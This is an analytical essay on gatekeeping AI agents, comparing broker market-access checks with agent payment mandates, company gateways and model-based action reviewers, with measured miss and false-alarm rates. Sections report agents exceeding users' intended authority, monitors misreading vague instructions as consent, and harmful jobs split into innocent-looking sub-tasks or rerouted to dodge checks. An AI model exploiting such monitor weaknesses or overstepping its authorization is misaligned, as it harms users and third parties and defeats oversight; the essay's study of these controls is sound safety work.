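The SEC could make brokers check orders because every order that reaches an exchange must use some broker's access. An AI agent's actions have no single point of access like that. In one job, an agent might buy shares, pay for a flight, change a company's database and send a document to another agent, each through a different firm's systems. A mandatory check would need a gatekeeper at each of these points. The possible gatekeepers differ a lot in how much they can see, what they stand to lose, and whether the law already requires them to check anything.

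### Agents with brokerage accounts

Brokers are the strongest candidates because the market access rule already applies to them. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with individual investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents. A customer links an agent running on an outside platform, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood's MCP server and opens a separate account for it. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) said the agent could use only the money the customer put into that account and the customer could disconnect it at any time.

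Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives sample instructions, such as buying $100 of a certain share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. At first the agents could trade only shares, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* limited them to "long" orders, so they could not bet on a falling price by selling borrowed shares. An agent can trade in only one account but can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

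Customers can review each order before the agent places it, or tell the agent to trade without asking. Robinhood has since added agents that customers set up inside its own app. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default, but does not make clear whether they also cover outside agents. It also announces agents that will trade continuously or on a schedule. Few people who want such agents are likely to approve every trade.

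Robinhood's terms state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders these agents place. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do. Robinhood also promises that its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. But customers instruct outside agents on another company's platform, and the announcement does not explain how the staff would see those instructions.

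These accounts are still a small part of Robinhood's business. Adoni reports interest from at least 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users within a month, and a Robinhood vice president told Fortune (2026) that the first version was mainly for technically skilled early adopters. But IG Group, eToro and other brokers have opened similar connections. By July, lawmakers were questioning the SEC about the safety of trading by AI agents, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

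### Does it matter who or what wrote the order?

Rule 15c3-5 defines market access by the connection to an exchange or alternative trading system, without mentioning who or what composed the order. FINRA's *Market Access* explains that the duty covers access a broker gives a customer "or any other person". The SEC wanted to limit the damage from trading errors, whether they came from a computer, a human or a malicious act. An order from an AI agent must therefore pass the same checks as one a person types in. Robinhood's contract can decide whether the broker or the customer bears a trading loss, but it cannot release a broker from a duty under an SEC rule.

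It is less clear which broker has that duty. Robinhood Securities' routing report (2026) shows that the broker sends customers' share orders to outside trading firms, such as G1 Execution Services, which pay for them. If an outside firm forwards an agent's order to an exchange under its own MPID, that firm has the duty, as Knight did for other brokers' orders in 2012. If the outside firm fills the order from its own shares, the order may never reach an exchange or alternative trading system, and the market access rule would not seem to apply. Robinhood can still run its own checks, but the firm with the legal duty may know nothing about the agent.

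FINRA has discussed AI agents but has not made new rules for them. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, when to involve a person and how to restrict what agents can do. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert writes that brokers are beginning to explore agents that execute trades, among other types, and that his observations create no new requirements. FINRA's chief information officer similarly said at a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

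Most of this advice concerns agents that brokers use themselves, so it offers little guidance on agents that customers bring. FINRA's findings on the market access rule are more useful. FINRA criticizes brokers that rely on several separate control systems and fail to consider a customer's activity as a whole. A Robinhood customer may have up to ten individual investing accounts, including the agent's, so a limit on the agent's account cannot replace a limit on the customer.

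The broker has little money at risk from these accounts. If a customer deposits $5,000 and the agent can neither borrow nor sell short, it can lose at most $5,000 of the customer's money. The SEC justified its rule in 2010 partly by the danger that a client's trading could ruin the broker, and that danger hardly exists here. A broker's main reasons to check an agent's orders are therefore the rule and its reputation. The deposit also protects the market from any single agent, but not from many agents making the same mistake. Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections allow Claude, so many customers' agents may well run on the same model.

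Lawyers from the firm Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask whether an agent that picks trades is giving investment advice and, if so, whether the legal adviser is the agent's developer, the platform or somebody else. They also point out that the law against spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) assumes that somebody formed that intent. These questions affect who might be punished afterwards, but a broker's software can still reject an order that is too large while they remain unresolved.

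Europe also relies mainly on existing rules. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, says the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. She thinks the EU's algorithmic trading rules could apply when an agent decides an order's price, quantity or timing.

### How a signed payment permission works

Card issuers and other payment firms are the next strongest candidates. They already approve or decline payments automatically, usually within seconds. Robinhood's agentic credit card, launched alongside the trading accounts, adds a simple check for agents. The agent gets its own virtual card, and the customer sets a spending limit and can choose to approve each purchase. But a spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent buys. If a customer sets a $50 limit for cake ingredients, the limit won't stop the agent from spending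 the $50 on something else.

AP2, a specification for payments by agents, ties the permission to a particular purchase. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify with a matching public key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one procedure for purchases that the user approves on the spot and another for purchases that the agent completes alone. Suppose a user wants a certain pair of sneakers if the price drops below $300 and does not want to wait at the screen. The purchase would go roughly like this:

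1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", which are permissions with conditions attached. The checkout mandate covers what it may buy, such as the model and size. The payment mandate covers how it may pay, such as a maximum of $300. Both contain the agent's public key, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that ordinary software controls, shows the mandates to the user and obtains a signature.
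3. The agent finds the sneakers for $280, and the merchant sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent fills in "closed" mandates for this one purchase and signs them with its own key. They include a code calculated from the merchant's description, which will no longer match if anyone alters the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the "credential provider", the firm that supplies the card details or other means of payment. That firm verifies the signatures, compares the purchase with the user's conditions and, if everything matches, releases a payment credential.
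6. The agent gives this credential to the merchant along with the checkout mandates. The merchant confirms that the order is the one it described and that it meets the user's conditions.
7. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is valid for this order and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

If the agent had chosen a pair for $320, the credential provider should have refused at step 5. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so no language model may run the approval screen or any of the checks. As in the market access rule, people set the conditions beforehand and predictable software applies them. It is less clear whether such software could judge a less precise task.

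One weakness of the procedure is that the merchant checks whether the order is what the user wanted, although it earns money if the sale goes through. This is close to the self-policing that the SEC refused to allow, though the signed records would help a customer who later disputed the purchase. Another weakness is that a verifier may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. The check is then only as good as the provider's procedures.

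An agent might also try to use the same open mandate at two shops. The specification forbids it to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one, but this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the agent might be an attacker. A credential provider that kept its own record of used mandates could enforce the rule much better, because it would see both payments while each shop would see only one.

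The specification leaves a larger gap on delegation. It says one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but treats this as out of scope. If the user's agent hires a second agent to find and buy the sneakers, version 0.2 does not define how the user's permission should pass to the second agent.

### What a payment firm stands to lose

The credential provider would be the natural gatekeeper for payments, since the agent cannot pay without its approval. Its loss from a bad purchase would depend on whether the law treats the purchase as authorized. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized credit card charges, so issuers and merchants normally bear most of the cost of card fraud. But a purchase by an agent that the customer deliberately connected may count as authorized, and then the customer may have to pay.

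A signed mandate could give the issuer a good reason to check purchases carefully. The mandate would be evidence that the user had agreed to a purchase that met their conditions, and it would count against the issuer if the issuer approved one that broke them. PayPal, which supports AP2, says accountability should rest with real-world parties such as the user, merchant or issuer, not the agent. The AP2 specification has no rule for how those parties should share a loss.

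AP2 is also voluntary. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping through agents, has an optional extension for AP2. UCP (2026) describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Under UCP's August version, the mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform have declared support for them. No law passed in 2026 appears to require card issuers to demand a signed mandate before paying for an agent's purchase.

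### Company gateways

A company can also put a gateway, a program that can refuse an action, between its agents and their tools. The gateway might let the restaurant manager's agent order up to $500 of ingredients from approved suppliers, but reject a $5,000 order or any attempt to open the payroll records. In *The Blueprint Already Exists*, the Substack writer ssavitt describes several designs. One intercepts each proposed action and blocks those that break rules the company wrote in advance. Another sorts actions into "pass", "warn" and "block", and a third pauses the agent to ask a person for approval.

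The company that runs the agent would be the gatekeeper. It is well placed to set limits because it knows its own business and can see every action that goes through its gateway. It also has a strong reason to stop its agent from wasting its money or deleting its data, although that kind of reason was not enough for Knight. The company may have much less reason to prevent harm to others, such as a person whose private details the agent sends to the wrong supplier.

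A gateway also covers only the connections that go through it. meelod predicts in *Useful Is Not Governable* that many companies will give their assistants new powers little by little. One person adds a plugin, another connects a database, and later a third automates the final click because doing it by hand is tedious. If these new connections bypass the gateway, it will cover a shrinking share of what the agent can do.

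The law does little so far to require such gateways. ssavitt expected the AI Act's duties to document risks and keep logs for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Logging an action also doesn't block it. ssavitt states that FINRA requires brokers to log what they ask AI systems and what the systems answer, but FINRA only suggests that firms may want to consider this. Aristidou expects DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' digital resilience, to require EU brokers to assess their MCP connections and suppliers, but a broker could assess a supplier thoroughly and still not check each action.

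### The service that receives a task

The operator of an A2A agent can refuse any task sent to the agent. But like a stock exchange, it sees only the requests it receives. The operator of a supplier's agent may not know that the restaurant's agent has just placed the same order with two other suppliers.

The operator of a hired agent has worse incentives than an exchange to catch a client's mistakes. Suppose a restaurant that normally buys 5 kilograms of tomatoes orders 500 by mistake. The supplier has good reason to check that the restaurant can pay, but if it can, the supplier makes a large sale. The supplier loses only if the restaurant refuses the delivery or takes its business elsewhere. Similarly, an operator is more likely to block tasks that could damage its own systems than tasks that harm the client.

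Some operators are banks, brokers or other regulated firms, and their existing duties apply when an agent asks them to move money or trade. But a general duty to check incoming tasks would bind everyone who runs an A2A agent, a large and changing group that includes many people unknown to any regulator. No 2026 law appears to impose such a duty.

### Information that no gatekeeper sees

Many exchanges between agents involve no trade, payment or company tool. One agent may just send another a summary, a customer list or advice. For example, a Robinhood customer's agent can read their entire order history and could pass it to another agent for analysis. Robinhood would see the first agent read the data but not what happened next. It warns customers that the data leaves its security environment once they share it with an AI provider.

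The best place to check information is where an agent first obtains it, because anyone who holds a copy can send it on. Robinhood could let agents read only the account in which they trade, which would match its existing limits on their trading. Robinhood would lose little money directly if an agent's copy of the data were passed on, since its terms make customers assume the risk of how outside providers use their data.

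The company that hosts the agent might be able to inspect outgoing messages, so a law could require it to check them. But the company would have to read private material, and often could not tell whether the user wanted to share it. A user who runs a model on a private computer has no outside host. Privacy laws may punish a harmful disclosure afterwards, but they do not provide an automatic check on every message like the one brokers apply to every order.

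### The case for copying market controls

Both ssavitt and meelod propose financial markets as a model for governing agents. ssavitt argues that when a computer acts for somebody, accountability requires a reliable record of what it knew and what it was allowed to do, because its output alone does not show why it acted. Financial firms already keep such records, and ssavitt wants AI agents to have them too, along with a gate that blocks any action without valid authorization.

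ssavitt compares this gate to a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and seller of a security and makes sure that both can complete the trade. But clearing takes place after the two sides have traded. The market access rule, which ssavitt does not mention, is a closer match because it stops an order before anyone can accept it. ssavitt also wants a record of human authorization for each particular action, and criticizes gates that merely apply rules written in advance. Brokers' checks are of that kind, and ssavitt's stricter version would bring back many of the approvals that people use agents to avoid. The essay is partly a business case for companies that would sell such gates, which may explain why it calls the two problems structurally identical.

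meelod makes a more cautious argument, starting from Knight: an agent's access to payments, databases or customer accounts should come with firm limits, as access to a market does. A company should separate what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. Regulators are thinking along similar lines. Adoni reports that Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, mentioned kill switches and circuit breakers as possible safeguards for agents that trade.

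meelod also explains where the comparison breaks down. A trading program does only a few kinds of things, while an agent may write code, search files and negotiate with people. Its behavior may change when a supplier updates the model, so a test that it passed last month may no longer mean much. And some of the worst harms have no price that a limit could refer to, such as an unfair hiring decision or a misleading medical summary. meelod concludes that finance offers good questions to ask about each system, such as who sets its limits and who can stop it, and that no single control will suit them all. This is a sensible conclusion, and it suggests that a law copied from the market access rule should begin with trades and payments, where the limits are easiest to define.

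### Can agents take another route?

One objection is that agents could avoid the checks because they work on an open network, where two of them can communicate over any internet connection. If the law required checks on A2A messages, the agents could send the same text by e-mail. If it required large AI companies to run the checks, a user could switch to a small foreign company. Work could move to unchecked agents even more easily than trading could move to a lax exchange, because setting up a new agent is much easier than setting up a new exchange.

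Relatively few organizations handle money, login credentials and regulated services. An instruction to buy shares may pass through ten agents in five countries, but a broker still has to place the order. An agent that books a flight needs an airline to issue the ticket and someone to accept the payment. In some markets, a few suppliers serve most of the firms. Adoni reports that two companies, MetaQuotes and Spotware, own most of the third-party platform technology that online brokers use, so checks built into their products could reach many brokers at once.

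This reply is convincing for trades and for most payments. It is weaker for cryptocurrency, which an agent with its own wallet can send without a bank or card issuer, and it does not work for information at all. It also depends on where the law puts the check. Robinhood advertised its new connection as a replacement for the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" that people use to connect agents elsewhere. An agent that uses a workaround, such as logging in as the customer, still has to send its orders through a broker, and the market access checks still apply. But it avoids the separate account and may be able to trade with everything the customer owns. A legal duty would cover such an agent if it applied to every trade or payment, but not if it applied only to the official connection for agents.

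## Can software judge a delegated task before it is carried out?

A broker's software checks an order by comparing a few of its fields with numbers and lists. A task for an AI agent usually arrives as a paragraph of ordinary language, often with files attached, and much of what could go wrong with it isn't recorded in a separate field that software could check the same way.

### An order and a task, field by field

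Compare an order to buy 300 shares of one company for at most $20 each with this instruction to an agent: "Book a venue for our awards dinner on November 14. We expect 200 guests and can spend $20,000. Sort out the details with whoever you hire."

| Part of the order | Nearest part of the task | Can software check it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Security: one company's shares | "A venue" | Only if the user has listed acceptable venues |
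| Side: buy | "Book", but also "sort out the details" | Only when the agent uses a tool with a fixed function, such as "pay" |
| Size: 300 shares | "200 guests" | Yes, after someone or something turns the phrase into a number of seats |
| Price: at most $20 | "Can spend $20,000" | Yes, if the limit covers every payment for the dinner |
| No equivalent | The purpose, the attached files, and what the agent may tell others | No |

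One solution is to turn the task into a form with fields for the date, the number of seats and the maximum price, much as AP2 does for purchases. Ordinary software could then check the form. But if a language model fills it in, the model may misread the task description, and every later check would then compare the booking with the wrong numbers. The user could fill in the form instead, which works for buying a pair of sneakers but less well for a job whose details emerge only as the agent talks to suppliers.

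### Checks that count and checks that judge

Software can run several useful checks on a task just by counting or matching:

- **Spending:** add the new price to what the agent has already paid or promised, and compare the total with the budget.
- **Rate:** count the tasks that the agent has sent in the last minute.
- **Duplicates:** look for a recent task with the same recipient, date and amount.
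- **Recipients:** look up the hired agent's operator in a list of approved firms.
- **Credentials:** confirm that the agent's login or signed permission is valid and covers this type of action.

Other checks need judgment about whether the task serves the user's purpose, whether the recipient should have the information in the task, and whether the user actually agreed to this step.

Simple automated checks take almost no time. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), checks on an agent's tool calls and memory took an average of 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds each, in tests that used a stand-in for the language model.

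But they cover only a small part of what people want from agents. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the standing instructions that software developers write in a plain-text file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code also has built-in controls that block actions by fixed rules. Yan collected 481 public instruction files, used a model to pick out 870 security rules, and looked for a built-in control that could enforce each one. Two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% of the rules had a control that covered the whole rule, or about 16% on a looser reading.

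A ban on running one particular command had a matching control. The rule "Never commit secrets or tokens" had none, because no built-in control checks the content of files for secrets. A rule to publish software only as part of a release also had none, because a control could block the publishing command every time but could not detect whether a release was under way.

These percentages understate what fixed software could do, because Yan did not count controls that need extra code, such as a scanner for passwords. They also come from programming, and rules about purchases would probably match a control more often. But many of the unmatched rules depend on a condition or a meaning that the controls cannot detect, and a dinner for 200 people poses the same difficulty.

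### What a price limit misses

Suppose the company's agent hires a second agent, run by an events firm on the company's approved list, to find the venue. The second agent first offers a hotel ballroom for $200,000. The spending check compares this with the $20,000 budget and rejects it at once, whether the high price came from a typing mistake, a faulty model or a hotel asking too much. The next offer, for $18,500, passes the check.

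But when the company's agent first asked for offers, it attached the guest list, a spreadsheet of 200 names, e-mail addresses and dietary needs. Sending the list cost nothing, so the spending check had no amount to review. The agent used a valid login to send a single message to an approved firm, so the message passed the other checks too. The company gave away 200 people's details, some of which may reveal a religion or an illness, even though every check worked correctly. The events firm needed only the number of guests, and perhaps the number of vegetarian meals, to make an offer.

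A stricter matching check could have stopped this by blocking any message that contains more than ten e-mail addresses. But a week later the venue may need the names so its staff can check people at the door, and the same rule would block that message too.

Anthropic had a similar problem with code, which may belong in a team's private storage but not in public storage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes new rules about which information may go where, and a check on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. That helps when the destination determines whether sending the information is acceptable, but here the file and the recipient could be the same both times, and only the reason for sending the list has changed.

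A language model could compare the attachment with the request and flag the 200 names as unnecessary for quoting a price. It could also interpret "sort out the details with whoever you hire" as permission to include them.

### How often do model judges get it wrong?

A model that approves or blocks actions can err by blocking a harmless action (a false alarm) or by allowing a harmful one (a miss).

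Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it should block. The system gave false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

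In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "sort out the details" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

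*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's aim was clear, but the instructions left open how much the agent could change or how risky the action was. The system missed 81.0% of the harmful actions overall. Among the actions that the classifier itself judged, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and had a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

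OpenAI uses a separate agent to review requests by Codex, its programming agent, to act outside a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, compared the reviewing agent's decisions with those of users. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of the real requests in their sample and denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

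*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber, reports the test closest to judging a delegated task. The researchers used a model to decide whether a plain-language request falls within an agent's job, and tested it on 2,180 messages to and from imagined agents for office work, messaging, banking and travel. With only a general description of each agent, the model approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. The researchers then gave it a list of permitted request types and revised the list once after studying its mistakes, which cut the figure to 4.7%.

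Nobody can write down every legitimate way to ask for something, so the list described types of request, and the model had to decide whether each request fitted one rather than look for an exact match. Pal and colleagues also checked only requests and final replies, so the model would not have seen a guest list sent out between the two.

In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behavior with 5.6% false alarms, while a guard that looked for fixed patterns caught 86% but gave false alarms on 78% of harmless cases. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven guards on four sets of agent activity. One of the seven was the paper's own guard, which tracks how risk builds up over a series of actions.

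| System and test | False alarms | Misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier, real actions (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 17% | Not stated |
| Claude Code's classifier, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% | 70.3% | Not stated |
| Codex's reviewer, real requests and artificial overreach (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% | 9.7% | Not stated |
| Uber's guard, messages for four kinds of agent (Pal and colleagues) | about 3.7% | 4.7% | 95 ms (median) |
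| Model judge, 8.1% rogue cases (*StepShield*) | 5.6% | 4.6% | Not stated |
| DreamGuard, the kind of data it learned from (Lin and colleagues) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| DreamGuard, tool use under attack (Lin and colleagues) | 29.4% | 23.1% | 34 ms |

The paired rows for Claude Code and for DreamGuard show how much the result depends on the test. A regulator that required "at most 1% false alarms" would also have to specify the test. It would need to limit misses too, because a guard can avoid false alarms by blocking very little. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a widely used safety model gave no false alarms but caught only 16.3% of the harmful cases.

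The judge's alerts are also less likely to be correct when harmful actions are rare. In *StepShield*, 8.1% of actions were harmful, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 actions would include 100 harmful ones. The same judge would catch about 95 of them but also block nearly 5,600 harmless actions, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. With the rates that Anthropic measured on real actions, about 17% of alerts would be correct.

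None of these tests had one company's agent hire another company's agent, and most involved programming or artificial tasks. Several come from the companies that sell the product. The tests show that a model can often recognize an action outside an agent's job, but not how well it would judge the guest list.

People may do even worse. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. Only 13.6% of them blocked it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but a clearly dangerous command is also easier to judge than an ambiguous one. Still, requiring a person to approve every handover would not necessarily be safer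 than using a model with a 10% miss rate.

Delay is a smaller problem. The guards that Lin and colleagues tested averaged between 0.016 and 19.4 seconds per decision. Twenty decisions at Uber's median would add about two seconds to a job, which hardly matters when the work takes several minutes, but at 19.4 seconds each they would add about six and a half minutes.

### Twenty checks in a row

A low rate of false alarms can still stop many sound jobs if each job has to pass many checks. Suppose that every check wrongly rejects 1% of harmless tasks and that the errors are independent. The chance of passing one check is 0.99, and the chance of passing 20 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. The checks therefore stop 18% of jobs that have nothing wrong with them. In general, the share is

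1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *p* is the false-alarm rate and *n* is the number of checks.

| False-alarm rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Claude Code, real actions) | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3.7% (Uber's guard) | 17% | 53% | 98% |
| 5.6% (*StepShield*'s judge) | 25% | 68% | over 99% |

Real errors are not independent. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that many guard models wrongly flag harmless actions when there is suspicious text earlier in the conversation. If one supplier's odd message stays in the record, it may cause every later check to reject the job. False alarms then cluster in fewer jobs, so the checks stop a smaller share of jobs than the table suggests, but a second attempt at a stopped job will probably fail for the same reason.

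An agent can continue a job after a rejection. In Claude Code, the classifier returns a reason and the agent tries a safer way. Anthropic stops the agent and asks the user only after three rejections in a row or 20 in a session. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the rejections it receives. If agents recovered from half of the false alarms, 20 checks with a 1% false alarm rate each would stop about 10% of sound jobs instead of 18%.

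An agent can recover from a rejected task more easily inside one company's product than between companies. A supplier that rejects a task may not want to explain its security rules to a stranger's agent, and without a reason the agent can only guess what to change.

Adding checks does not reliably reduce the number of harmful actions missed. If two checks on the same action each missed 17% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only about 3%. But two models that read the same vague instruction may both mistake it for consent. And when 20 checks each cover a different step, a harmful step may be examined only once.

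### Harms without a price

People disagree about how much protection fixed limits can provide when the software doesn't understand the task. Supporters of these limits argue that they cap the damage whatever the agent was trying to do. An agent with $20,000 in its account may book an unsuitable venue, but it can't spend $200,000. A model that judges tasks can't provide the same certainty. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers like theirs to provide "deterministic guarantees", and their testers found cases in which their reviewer wrongly approved commands.

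Critics reply that the worst harms from agents have no price, as meelod argued about hiring decisions and medical summaries. Yan's figures give this some support. The model that sorted the rules found a built-in control for 31.5% of the rules about destructive commands, but for only 5.6% of those about personal data. The exact figures are unreliable because the model tended to find too many matches and only 54 rules were about personal data.

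The critics are right about spending limits, but a fixed limit can also restrict what information the agent has. The company could keep the guest list where the agent cannot read it and tell the agent only that there will be 200 guests, 30 of them vegetarian. The agent then cannot leak the names, however badly it misunderstands the task. This is as certain as a spending limit and requires no judgment when the task is sent. The drawback is that the agent can't draw up a seating plan until somebody gives it the list, and that person has to judge whether sharing it is safe.

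Access limits of this kind are cruder than credit limits because the number of records is a poor measure of harm. If one guest is hiding from a violent former partner, disclosing that guest's name could do more damage than disclosing the other 199, but a limit of ten names per message would allow it.

Anthropic tried to rank harms that have no set price by having a model grade them from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0, deleting rows from a working company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A scale like this can help a company decide which actions need the strictest checks. But the model graded sessions that had already happened, while a check before the action would have to predict the harm.

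Anthropic has also designated some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve. The user can proceed only by leaving the automatic mode or running the command personally. For these actions, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, which was the cause of most of the misses that Anthropic examined, but it still has to recognize that a file contains a secret.

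### When review comes too late

The SEC left the search for fraud and manipulation to staff who review trades afterwards. This can work in a stock market because most of the damage is financial, and exchanges can sometimes reverse it, as they did with many of Goldman's mistaken options trades.

Suppose somebody at the company reviews the agent's work on the dinner an hour after it finishes. Later review helps with some mistakes much more than others:

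- If the agent booked the wrong date, the reviewer can cancel and may lose a deposit.
- If it paid too much, the reviewer can ask for a refund or dispute the charge.
- If it sent the guest list, the reviewer can ask the events firm to delete the file and can warn the guests. But the firm's agent is opaque, so the reviewer cannot see whether it kept a copy or passed the list to a hotel.

In the guest list example, the review mainly protects the guests at the next dinner. It may lead the company to restrict the agent's access, and the prospect of a damages claim may make the events firm more careful, but neither makes the names private again.

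Anthropic's handling of delegation has the same limitation. When a Claude Code agent gives part of a job to another agent, the classifier judges the task first and can refuse it. Anthropic checks then because the second agent will treat the instruction as if it came from the user, which makes an unauthorized task harder to recognize later. After the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the first agent not to trust the results, but this does not undo what the second agent has done. The review requires a full record of the second agent's actions, which an opaque agent at another company would not provide.

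Software can sometimes check beforehand whether an action is reversible. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier now receives information about whether the project has any. A booking agent could similarly look up whether a venue allows free cancellation. The company could let reversible bookings go ahead and review them later, while requiring approval for the rest.

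A delay could serve a similar purpose for information. A company's gateway could hold any file addressed to an outside firm for an hour, giving a reviewer time to stop the guest list from being sent. But the hotel might give the ballroom to someone else in the meantime, and the delay would be useless if nobody looked at the file. At Citigroup, the desk responsible for monitoring the mistaken basket received 284 alerts and did not act on them.

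## How can limits hold when an agent chooses its subcontractors at runtime?

The SEC lets a gatekeeper hand some of its checks to another firm only if that firm is a registered broker, has signed a contract and has passed a thorough investigation. An AI agent may choose a subcontractor in seconds, relying on a card that the subcontractor's own operator wrote, so nobody has time to investigate before the work starts. The subcontractor may be opaque, unregistered and unknown to anyone responsible for the job.

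Suppose a company gives its agent $10,000 to organize a small conference. The agent hires five others to arrange the venue, food, travel, printing and equipment, and each of those hires five more. The job now involves 30 handovers, and the company did not choose any of the 25 agents hired in the second round.

### Where along the chain should the check run?

At the first link, the company's own gateway could check each task that its agent hands to the other five. The gateway has access to the company's instructions and the whole budget, so it can reject a plan that spends $6,000 on printing and leaves too little for the venue. But it cannot check what the printing agent does next.

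Checking all 30 handovers could catch a food agent that turns a request for 80 lunches into an order for 800. The delay would be small because the five branches work in parallel, so no branch waits for more than two checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of sound tasks, about 26% of jobs like this one will have at least one false alarm. A law would also have to bind every operator in the chain.

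Even then, each operator would see only its own part of the job. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that someone can split a harmful job into sub-tasks that all look innocent.

The last link is where the job reaches an outside system, for example when a card issuer pays the printer. Knight lacked a check at that point. The issuer sees the actual price and recipient after every agent has had a chance to change them, but it doesn't know how many lunches the company wanted. If the 25 agents pay through several issuers, no issuer sees the total.

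| Where the check runs | What it can use | What it misses | Checks for the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | The company's instructions and whole budget | Everything the hired agents do next | 5 |
| Every link | The task at each handover | How the parts add up | 30 |
| Last link | The actual payment or action | The purpose, and payments through other firms | One per payment or action |

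JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, supports checking riskier agents when they act. It argues that tests before deployment may not be enough, because some of an agent's behavior develops only while it works. For payments, the last link in the chain of agents is also the hardest to avoid, but information may have no last link.

A card issuer at the end of the chain still needs to find out what the company allowed at the start. Copying the company's spending limit into every task would be the simplest way, but agents working on different tasks could then each spend up to the full limit and together exceed it.

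### What happens to a $10,000 limit

If every agent inherits the full limit, each of the last 25 can commit $10,000, for a total of $250,000. None of them has exceeded its own limit. If each hired five more, the total would be $1.25 million. In general, a limit of *L* becomes

*L* × *b*<sup>*d*</sup>,

where *b* is the number of agents that each one hires and *d* is the number of rounds of hiring.

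The company could instead divide the limit. Each of the first five agents would get $2,000, and each of the last 25 would get $400. If every agent divides its share correctly, the total cannot exceed $10,000. But suppose 24 of the last agents spend $300 each and the 25th needs $700 for a projector. The whole job would cost $7,900, which is under the limit, yet the 25th agent has only $400 and cannot use what the others left unspent. The same problem arises when a broker splits a client's limit among exchanges.

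A shared ledger avoids this by keeping one running total for the whole job:

1. An agent that has found a price asks the ledger to reserve the money.
2. The ledger program adds the amount to everything the agents have already spent or reserved. If the total is no more than $10,000, it records the reservation and returns a one-time code. Otherwise it refuses.
3. The agent gives the code to the payment firm, which confirms it with the ledger before paying.
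4. The ledger program records the actual price as spent. If the purchase falls through or the code expires, it releases the money.

The program must finish step 2 for one request before starting on the next. If $600 is left and two agents each ask for $500 at the same moment, both requests could pass if they are checked separately, and the job would cost $10,400.

Agents should also wait to reserve money until they are ready to buy. If each of the 25 agents reserved $500 while still comparing prices, the first 20 would reserve the whole budget, and the other five couldn't buy anything until a reservation expired.

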